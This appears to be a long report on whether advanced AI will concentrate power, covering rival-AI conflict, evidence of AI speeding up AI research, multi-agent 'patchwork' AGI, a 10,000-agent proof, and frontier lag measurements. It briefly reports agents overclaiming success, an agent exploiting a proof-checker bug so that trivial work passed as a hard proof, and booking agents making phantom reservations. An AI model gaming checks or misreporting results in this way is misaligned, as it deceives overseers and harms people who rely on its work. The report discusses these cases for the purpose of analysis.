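It also depends on the AIs failing independently, which copies of one model don't do. Separate developers may create a milder version of the same problem by using similar data and training methods. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the standard method produces no aligned AIs, and a 50% chance that it aligns one AI in five. Each AI still has a 10% chance of being aligned. But the chance that at least one of ten AIs is aligned falls from 65% to about 45%, and adding more AIs can't raise it above 50%.

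More varied designs would reduce this shared risk. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein caution that the more AIs differ, the harder it may be to align them all by the same method. If developers found a method that worked, similarity would help because they could apply it to every system.

An ally is also less useful if the AIs never stop fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, even if many of the combatants wished them well. Humanity would take the risk of a single ruler only once, but the risk of conflict recurs every year. If a multipolar world had a 2% chance each year of a war that killed everyone, humanity's chance of survival would fall below 10% after about 114 years. With an annual risk of 0.1%, this would take about 2,300 years. The preference for many powers therefore needs some reason to expect peace among them.

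One possible reason is that rivals could form coalitions against any power that threatened to dominate, as states have often done. Suppose the leader has 30 units of power and four rivals have 20 each. The leader can beat any one of them, but together they have 80. If the leader doubles its power every month while the rivals double theirs every two months, it overtakes all four combined after just under three months. Until then, they can stop it if they notice the danger and agree to act.

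A coalition needs an agreement between AIs, which the Lag-Attack-Defense model rules out. Its members have a stronger reason to keep their word than a leader does, since each expects to be a later target if the coalition fails. But that reason disappears once they have contained the leader, and the members may then start to fight each other. Coalitions therefore make a single winner less likely, but they are little evidence that the resulting world would be peaceful.

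These doubts also affect what people should do. Creating more AI projects would tend to shorten the lags between them and so favour several powers over a single winner. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are unsure that it would make humanity safer overall, since more projects would make it harder to agree never to build power-seeking AIs or to detect and disable dangerous ones. They are more confident in measures that would make failed attacks worse for the attacker and keep AIs uncertain of their rivals' strength.

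### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published new evidence on how fast AI is improving, the company's record of *pretraining loss*, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the model's loss is the average over all the words in the test. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, so a lower loss means better prediction.

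OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. That means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

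This is the left-hand side of Bostrom's equation, the speed of improvement, and it doesn't measure how much of the effort came from AI. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offered a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, improvement should slow when the backlog runs out, whereas a feedback loop should sustain it or speed it up. A few more models may be enough to distinguish the two explanations.

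The loss record is also a poor guide to total progress. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more useful. Most of that progress came from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. The test sample was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement.

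The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests a different cause based on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On this index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies gained from the same training technique at different times, because AI agents that help write code, which some people credited for Anthropic's speedup, were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. The data are sparse, but if this reading is right, it supports Hanson, because a major innovation reached a rival after about a year and the rival then moved ahead.

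A test of whether AI can do AI research provides more direct evidence about the feedback loop itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. The group asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best agent achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The answer given to the title's question is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", a warning about relying on agents' own reports of their success.

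In October 2026, AI could not do this kind of research alone, but it could still add optimisation power by working with people. Owen and Bye note that AI can already write software for AI research, create datasets and optimise a system towards a defined measure. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the other 20%, research would go five times as fast. After that one-off gain, the human work would limit any further acceleration until AI could do it too. The Epoch result suggests that this work includes inventing new methods.

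It was one test of one invention, and AI is improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, found in November that the abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027.

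Developers are concerned enough about the loop to discuss limits on it. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that none cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also pointed out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. A limit that worked would affect the number of winners as well as safety, because followers could catch up while the leader waited.

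Recalcitrance is harder to observe. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. An AI that could redesign only its own code would have missed most of that improvement, although AI can also help collect and filter data. Every design and dataset in the study was public, so any rival could have used them.

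In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a number, *r*, that plays much the same role as Bostrom's recalcitrance. It is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If *r* is above 1 once AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, even with no new hardware, and if it is below 1, progress slows.

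Past data may make *r* look too high. Some inventions work better in larger training runs, and companies kept increasing the size of their runs, so part of the apparent gain from new ideas came from more computing. To correct for this, Davidson would train a model with the new methods but only last year's amount of computing. In an example with invented numbers, this reduces a year's efficiency gain from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times. The growth rate falls by about a quarter, which would be enough to take *r* from 1.2, where progress accelerates, to 0.9, where it slows. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because he thinks companies measure their progress every few months, before computing has grown much. He has asked them to publish the figures so that outsiders can check.

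## Patchwork AGI: superintelligence as many systems working together

The Lag-Attack-Defense model starts with a single AI that pursues its own goals. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that people could get superhuman abilities from AI without building any such agent. It described "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that each perform a bounded task and together cover almost everything people want done. There might then be no first superintelligence, and so no first builder for the common-good principle to apply to.

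### Services instead of an agent

Drexler began by observing that engineers improve AI through research and development, which consists of tasks such as designing networks, running experiments and testing products. If AI can eventually do every human task, it can do these too, and it will probably take them over a few at a time. Better tools then help produce better tools, as in Bostrom's intelligence explosion, but the improvement happens across a whole research process, and no system has to rewrite itself.

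One of the services would be developing new services. When a customer asked for something that no existing system could do, other systems would design, build and test a new one that could. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that automated service development "is general intelligence".

Drexler uses translation as an example of a safe service. The best possible translation system might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and law, but it would still take in one text, produce another and stop. If its developers train it for quality and low cost, the training penalizes any computing it uses for something else. Drexler concluded that vast knowledge need not make a system strategic.

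Drexler also separated the development of a service from its use, so that customers receive a stable product that its makers have tested. This separation can favour large developers. He pointed out that a central development system for self-driving cars could learn from millions of miles of driving a day, far more than a firm with ten cars could record. So very few companies could be able to build these services, even if there were a great many of them.

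### How a patchwork could become general

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, applied a similar idea to AI agents, which can use tools and act over many steps. They work at Google DeepMind, and by artificial general intelligence (AGI) they mean a system that can do any task people routinely do. Their *patchwork hypothesis* is that this ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Four things would help to bring that about:

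- **Complementary skills.** Agents have different tools, training and instructions, so one can often do what another can't.
- **Cheap specialists.** The best general model costs too much for most jobs, and businesses often choose something "good enough".
- **Routing.** An agent or program sends each task to whichever agent does it best, or splits the task between several.
- **Shared protocols.** Standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let agents find and use one another's tools and skills.

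Routing has some experimental support. *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (2025) describes a small controller model that could answer questions itself or consult o3, a much stronger OpenAI model. When its instructions encouraged consultation, the pair outperformed o3 alone on three of four sets of problems and matched it on the fourth. The controller helped by rephrasing the questions.

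*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes building almost everything this way. A small general model would split a question about a new drug, for example, between a biochemistry specialist and a legal one. Only the specialists needed for each question would run, which would save energy and might let the whole system fit on a phone. Users running it on their own phones would be more independent than those renting a service, although they would still rely on whoever trained the specialists.

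Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the patchwork with a financial report that may be too much for any single agent:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in those figures.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

None of the four could have produced the report alone, but that may be only because each has one tool. A single agent that could search, read filings and run code might do the whole job, so the example is clearer evidence of a division of labour than of a new kind of intelligence.

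Their test for recognising a patchwork AGI is stricter. The network must routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. To detect one, they would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

Oddly, this test can find less evidence of a patchwork as individual agents improve, even if the network stays equally capable. Suppose a network can do 95 of 100 varied jobs and its best member can do 60 alone. The other 35 jobs are evidence of a patchwork. If next year's best agent can do 94 alone, only one job remains as evidence, although the network can still do 95.

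A patchwork AGI could emerge without a single launch. Skills could accumulate slowly, or a better orchestrator could make an existing network general almost overnight. Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice the change at first. They would also count a network that includes people as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the AI agents set the objectives and hired the humans for narrow or physical jobs.

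### From general intelligence to superintelligence

A network that matched one person at everything would still fall well short of superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, uses a stricter test, a comparison with large organisations. It describes four routes to passing that test, and all four could happen at once.

| Route | How it would work | Main uncertainty |
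|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing, larger models and more data | How much ability each increase buys |
| New methods | Researchers replace or greatly change today's way of building AI | When a breakthrough will come, and what new problems it will bring |
| Groups of agents | Many AGIs work together as an organisation or a market | How abilities emerge in complex groups |
| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up the research that produces better AI | Whether progress explodes or fades |

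The third route could lead to a market, in which prices guide agents with different owners, or to something like a company, with one agent in charge. Genewein and colleagues think central direction might suit AIs better than people, because AIs can exchange information so quickly. If each human manager can supervise ten people, an organisation of 10,000 workers needs four layers of management. An AI chief executive that could follow 10,000 conversations at once wouldn't need the layers in between.

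Groups might also improve themselves. Specialists save resources, which can be used to run more agents, and a larger group has room for more specialists. But Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, since many are the same general model with different instructions. Their gains often come from doing more work in parallel. They say it is an open question whether copies of one model can achieve more together than the sum of their separate efforts.

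Several obstacles could slow this route. More agents need more chips and electricity, and a larger group on a fixed budget spends more of it on communication. Governments might also deliberately slow development after an accident. The group's work can also be hard to judge. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but had no power to stop the cheating.

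Another possible barrier is that AI learning mainly from human writing may be unable to form really new concepts, which could keep each system near the human level. Groups would then matter more, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that a large enough group might still exceed what human organisations can do.

### Why a group might think better

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that major discoveries will come from diverse teams of AI agents. They draw on research about human science and on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page about groups that solve hard problems. For example, an engineer who improves a design by changing one part at a time gets stuck when no single change helps. A colleague who changes two parts at once may then find an improvement, and the first engineer can make progress again. A second engineer who also changed one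 part at a time would have got stuck in the same place, however talented he was.

Diversity also keeps unpopular ideas alive. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be correct. If everyone had weighed the evidence alike, that work might have stopped. Singer and Garzino Demo add that a team can include both cautious and speculative members, whereas one researcher finds it hard to be both.

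This is a good argument for using agents that reason differently, but it doesn't require them to have different owners. One company could train a cautious model and a speculative one and use both.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and treat intelligence as social. In their account, language, writing and law let human groups do things that no member fully understood. They expect AI to continue this pattern, with billions of people working alongside even more AI agents. They call the older vision of a single godlike mind "almost certainly wrong".

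Evans and colleagues draw part of their evidence from individual models. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate when they work on a problem, with different perspectives that question and correct one another. The debates appeared even though developers had rewarded the base models only for accuracy, and accuracy on hard problems improved when the researchers amplified them. But if one model can contain a useful debate, the social nature of reasoning is a weak reason to expect many separate systems, because it is also compatible with one very large model that contains such debates.

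### Teams against single agents

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that assembled services could compete with a unified system. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) used writing that essay as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he wrote, and it is hard to see how separate services would share it. He also noted that systems trained as a whole were already outperforming systems engineers had assembled from hand-designed parts. If many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to build those abilities once, in a single system that learns new tasks quickly.

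Large language models have mostly developed as Ngo expected, since the same model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. The gaps that a patchwork would fill have also narrowed. Tomašev and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours, but by late 2026 the strongest agents often completed a day's work or more. The argument from cost holds up better, because a smaller model may do a routine job for less money even if a general model can do everything.

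Controlled experiments help answer the narrower question of whether a team of agents makes better use of the same computing than one agent does. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave teams and single agents the same tools and a matched computing budget, so each team member had fewer steps. Depending on the team, the agents worked separately and then pooled their answers, talked as equals, worked under an orchestrator that directed and checked them, or combined the last two arrangements.

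| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The team columns give the change relative to the single agent, so +81% in financial analysis means the score rose from 35% to 63%. Across all tasks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%.

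Financial analysis suits a team because agents can study news, filings and operations at the same time. It is close to the patchwork example, and teams helped most there. Crafting an object in *Minecraft*, by contrast, is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, but only the third agent's work was necessary.

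Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. If this holds for newer models, teams will lose their advantage on one task after another as individual agents improve. But the starting score explains only part of the results, and how easily the work can be divided among agents seems to matter more. On three tasks where single agents scored between 32% and 35%, the best team's gain ranged from 2% to 81%.

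Coordination failures caused less extra work in teams with an orchestrator. On a measure of that work, these teams amplified errors 4.4 times, compared with 17.2 times for teams whose members worked separately. In their final answers, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as a single agent. The best team for financial analysis had an orchestrator, while the best for web searches had none, so performance alone doesn't always favour putting one agent in charge.

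Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with teams of agents on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning. When both had the same number of tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) for thinking, single agents did as well as teams or better. They attribute this to information lost in messages between agents. An agent that reads another agent's summary of a document can't recover what the summary left out. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent struggles to use a long text, or when the team gets more computing power.

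That last condition is important because a rich company can increase its budget. Even with a bigger budget, adding agents doesn't always help. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes earlier findings that gains can level off or reverse as a team grows. However, the largest public test so far succeeded.

### Ten thousand agents and one owner

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that resolves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether they could make a smoothly moving fluid reach infinite speed in a finite time. The proof establishes that they can, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company's agents found it:

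1. On 1 September, staff began giving groups of agents different versions of several famous problems. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours.
3. Staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used the company's Codex tool to gather the best insights from each and share them.
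5. When a better-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.
6. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 had a proof. Another model took 17 hours to write it in a form that a computer could check.

The agents used about 130 billion tokens on the problem and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens (roughly 36,000 words), so they did most of their thinking separately. If all 10,000 worked for the full 88 hours, they put in about a hundred years of work. Tran and Kiela's results suggest that a single agent might have used the same amount of computing more efficiently, but at the same speed it would have needed about a century to use that much.

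The run also supports part of the case for diversity. The groups worked separately for a time and then exchanged results, much like the partly independent clusters that Singer and Garzino Demo recommend. But every agent ran on the same internal model. OpenAI varied the prompts and starting points instead, so one developer produced a useful range of approaches without an outside supplier.

For the same reason, the run is a poor example of a patchwork. The agents were copies of one general model, whereas Tomašev and colleagues describe agents with complementary skills. It is also unclear whether the group passed the first part of their test, because nobody tested what one agent could do in a hundred years.

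About 10,000 AI instances solved the problem, but they all belonged to one project. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved the agents, replaced the model they ran on, and decided when to publish and not to claim the prize. Dividing work among many AIs does not by itself distribute power. The agents divided the mathematics among themselves, but that gave no one outside the company any say over it.

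Few others could have attempted the run. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that the model was not public and that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also reported a cost in the "millions of dollars". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model.

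This barrier may fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task drops at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a run that cost $4 million in 2026 would cost about $4,000 after five years and $4 after ten. Many more people could then solve problems as hard as this one. In competitive fields such as cyberdefence, however, each side needs better AI than its opponents, so a model that used to be the best may not be much use, even at a low price.

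People outside OpenAI also contributed to the result. Quanta Magazine traced the central method to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced infinite speeds in related equations, but only with a force that was not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, on closely related problems, and rumours of their progress prompted OpenAI's attempt. OpenAI says it saw none of their work before they released it, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. A researcher who rents agents from such a company may therefore be giving useful work to a competitor.

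### Whom the principle binds in a network

If superintelligence emerges from many agents with many owners, each developer's good intentions won't be enough. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three rival AI booking services in San Francisco each make phantom reservations so that their own users will get a table. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Although every system does what its owner asked, the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people unable to eat.

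A deposit on every reservation might fix this, but making each AI more obedient would not. The common-good principle would then have to apply to the market's rules as well as to the systems in it. Tomašev and colleagues propose running agents in a controlled market, with approved gateways to outside data and human checks before an agent's output affects the real world. They also propose safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. Agents whose job is to book tables or pay bills would be hard to keep separate from the real world. The plan mainly aims to prevent harm and leaves open how to share the benefits.

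Responsibility is harder to assign too, which Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands". Suppose the four agents in their financial example belong to four companies, and the finished report contains a false profit figure. Agent B found an outdated filing, C misread a number in it, D calculated a trend from that number, and A passed the result on without checking. Each owner can blame the other three. Gains are spread out in the same way. If the report sells for $100 and each owner receives $25, none of them has a fortune to share, even if millions of such sales every day bring in an immense sum across the whole network. A tax on each sale would raise money without the need to work out which agent had earned it.

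A network may also be less dispersed than it looks. If all four companies rent the same underlying model, its developer has the final say over all of them. A regulator, or anyone who wanted to capture the network, could reach all of it through that developer. An orchestrator that most customers use, or a protocol that one firm controls, could give its owner similar power.

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems check one another, much as branches of government do. For instance, a labour ministry's AI might audit a company's hiring software for bias. They argue that "no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself". But the audit would not be independent if the ministry rented its AI from the developer that also supplies the hiring software. The ministry would need a model that this developer could neither alter nor withdraw.

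## The AI frontier in late 2026: how far ahead is the leader?

The chance that one developer ends up alone depends partly on how far behind its nearest rival is. In autumn 2026, public tests put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within weeks of one another. The best *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were roughly three to seven months behind, depending on who measured and what they tested.

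### Three companies at the front

Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives the standings for 18 November on an index that combines many benchmarks. Google's new Gemini 4 Neon was third with 61 points, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), from the same testers, reported that an older Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place three weeks earlier, although only selected users could try it. Carbon scores 60 points, so Google fell from first to third even though its best score rose by a point.

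The ranking also depends on the type of work. On a separate index for coding agents, Artificial Analysis scored Neon at 59 and Fable 5.2 at 58, and Neon cost less than half as much per task.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows a similar contest. In October, *The Epoch Brief* reported scores of 169 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In November, it reported that Fable 5.2 had since set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Models with the same rounded score can still differ in capability. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance for Claude Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower than Astra.

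On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows manageably with the size of the table, and the proofs establish that no method of calculating the permanent keeps the number manageable in this way.

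The two releases are good evidence that both companies could solve the problem by that date. They are weaker evidence of how far apart the companies were, because either company could have found a proof earlier and held it back until its rival published.

### From scores to months

To express a gap in months, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the follower's score and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the calculation goes like this:

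1. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November 2026. It scores 337 on an index designed for comparing models over time.
2. The first closed model to reach that level was Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September.
3. The lag at release was therefore 64 days.

By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed, because it keeps growing until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, which scores 323, was 177 days behind.

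The same number of months can represent different amounts of progress. Kimi is 31 points below Fable 5.2, which scores 368, and Ergo is 14 points below Kimi, yet each gap comes to about three months. Kimi's lag is the time since the leader was at Kimi's level, and Moonshot may need more or less time than that to reach 368.

The method also works for the leading companies. Google released Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, and it tied with Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. Google was therefore at least 29 days behind, counting to the partner release, or 42 days, counting to the public release. The lag was longer if an earlier model reached that score before Fable 5.1.

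In cybersecurity, open-weight models are further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart give the scores as 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for its GPT-5.5 from April. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

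The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a somewhat shorter lag for two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's estimate is shorter than Epoch AI's partly because AISI measured the time between the models' releases, whereas Epoch AI counted up to October, at least a month after GLM-5.3 came out.

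Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged the frontier in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier average was three months, so open-weight developers have roughly kept pace without catching up.

| Follower | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 3 December | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, 3 December | 177 days | Raschka |
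| Leading open-weight models, average since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model in cybersecurity, October | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Two open-weight models in cybersecurity, at release | 4–7 months | AISI |

Some people have expected the gap to close. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin extended the trend on one index until the lag reached zero on that date, but found a steady lag of just under five months across 18 benchmarks. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

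### What the measurements leave out

All these lags compare models that companies have released, at least to selected users. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader keeps each new model private for three months and a follower releases its own immediately, a public lag of three months means a true lag of six. If both wait three months, the public lag equals the true lag, and if only the follower waits, the public lag is longer than the true one.

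OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a model that nobody outside the company could use, so the frontier is ahead of what the public can test. The size of that gap is the most important unknown in this comparison, because a company trying to dominate its rivals would use its best private model.

Benchmarks can also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. This is probably because developers train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The analysis also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

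The gap may also be larger on practical work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. According to Mantell and Stewart, the leading closed models did best on well-defined jobs like coding and data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even with those. The test was small, with one attempt per task, but its tasks were closer to paid work than those in most benchmarks.

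Comparisons over several years are also difficult because old tests become too easy. The research firm SemiAnalysis handles this by comparing models within one era at a time, with the era's best result set to 100. At the start of one era, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 averaged 39.9 over four tests, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had reached 94.1 on the same scale, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. Despite this near-parity, the best open-weight model was still months behind two years later, because the closed models had kept improving.

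### Counting owners, layer by layer

An AI product depends on chips designed by one company and made by another, on data centres that house those chips, and on a model trained there. Each layer has its own owners, and some layers have far fewer owners than others. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain much more finely, into 14 layers and 137 elements.

Only a few companies design leading AI chips. Nvidia is so central that researchers measure everyone's computing capacity in equivalents of its H100 chip. Google designs its own chips, which Broadcom produces. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Broadcom doubled the total computing power of the Google chips it shipped in one quarter of 2026, so Nvidia's customers have some alternative.

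Manufacturing has a tighter bottleneck. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. Packaging joins a processor to its memory and makes it usable. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan could interrupt the supply to every leading developer at once.

Most of the finished chips then go to the United States. Bogaart and colleagues put the American share of the computing power delivered since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%. 何 adds that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, so the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. The report attributes this to weaker chip models and export controls.

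Within countries, computing power is more dispersed. In *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, Liang (2026) counts more than 60 giant data centres, built or under construction, three of them in China. Together they have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or about 27% of the world's deployed total, so most of the computing is in smaller sites.

Three companies lead in models, and there are few other substantial providers of closed models. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about AI research, counted four in all in its review of 2025. It described the open-weight field as far more crowded, although most users choose from only a few open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on a leading index were closed and the next four were open-weight.

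AI applications have a great many owners. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in far northern New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. These users would keep their models even if every leading AI company closed its service.

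| Layer | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|
| Chip design | A few companies |
| Chip packaging | Nearly all in Taiwan |
| Computing power | 72% in the United States, about 10% in China |
| Closed frontier models | Three leading companies, about four substantial providers |
| Open-weight models | Many developers, but a few models get most of the use |
| Applications | Very many owners |

When a few companies own a layer of the AI supply chain, rules imposed on them can reach everyone who builds on that layer. A government that wanted to slow all frontier development would find it easier to restrict chips than to inspect every application. But conditions on chips are a poor way to decide who benefits from the applications, since a chip's seller may not know how the buyer will use it.

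Geography is also an imperfect guide to control. Liu and Turobov link companies based in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain, but operations on Swiss territory to one. For Vietnam, they link its own companies to one position and operations on its territory to four. They caution that neither kind of link shows that the government has control.

Even so, the United States has most of the computing power, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American companies. There are several projects at the frontier, but there may be only one government that could give them orders.

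### What a lead is worth

A lead is worth more the faster the leader grows, and researchers often measure that growth in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently developers use it. If the follower is on the same path as the leader, only later, the leader's advantage is:

advantage = (growth factor per year)^(lag in years)

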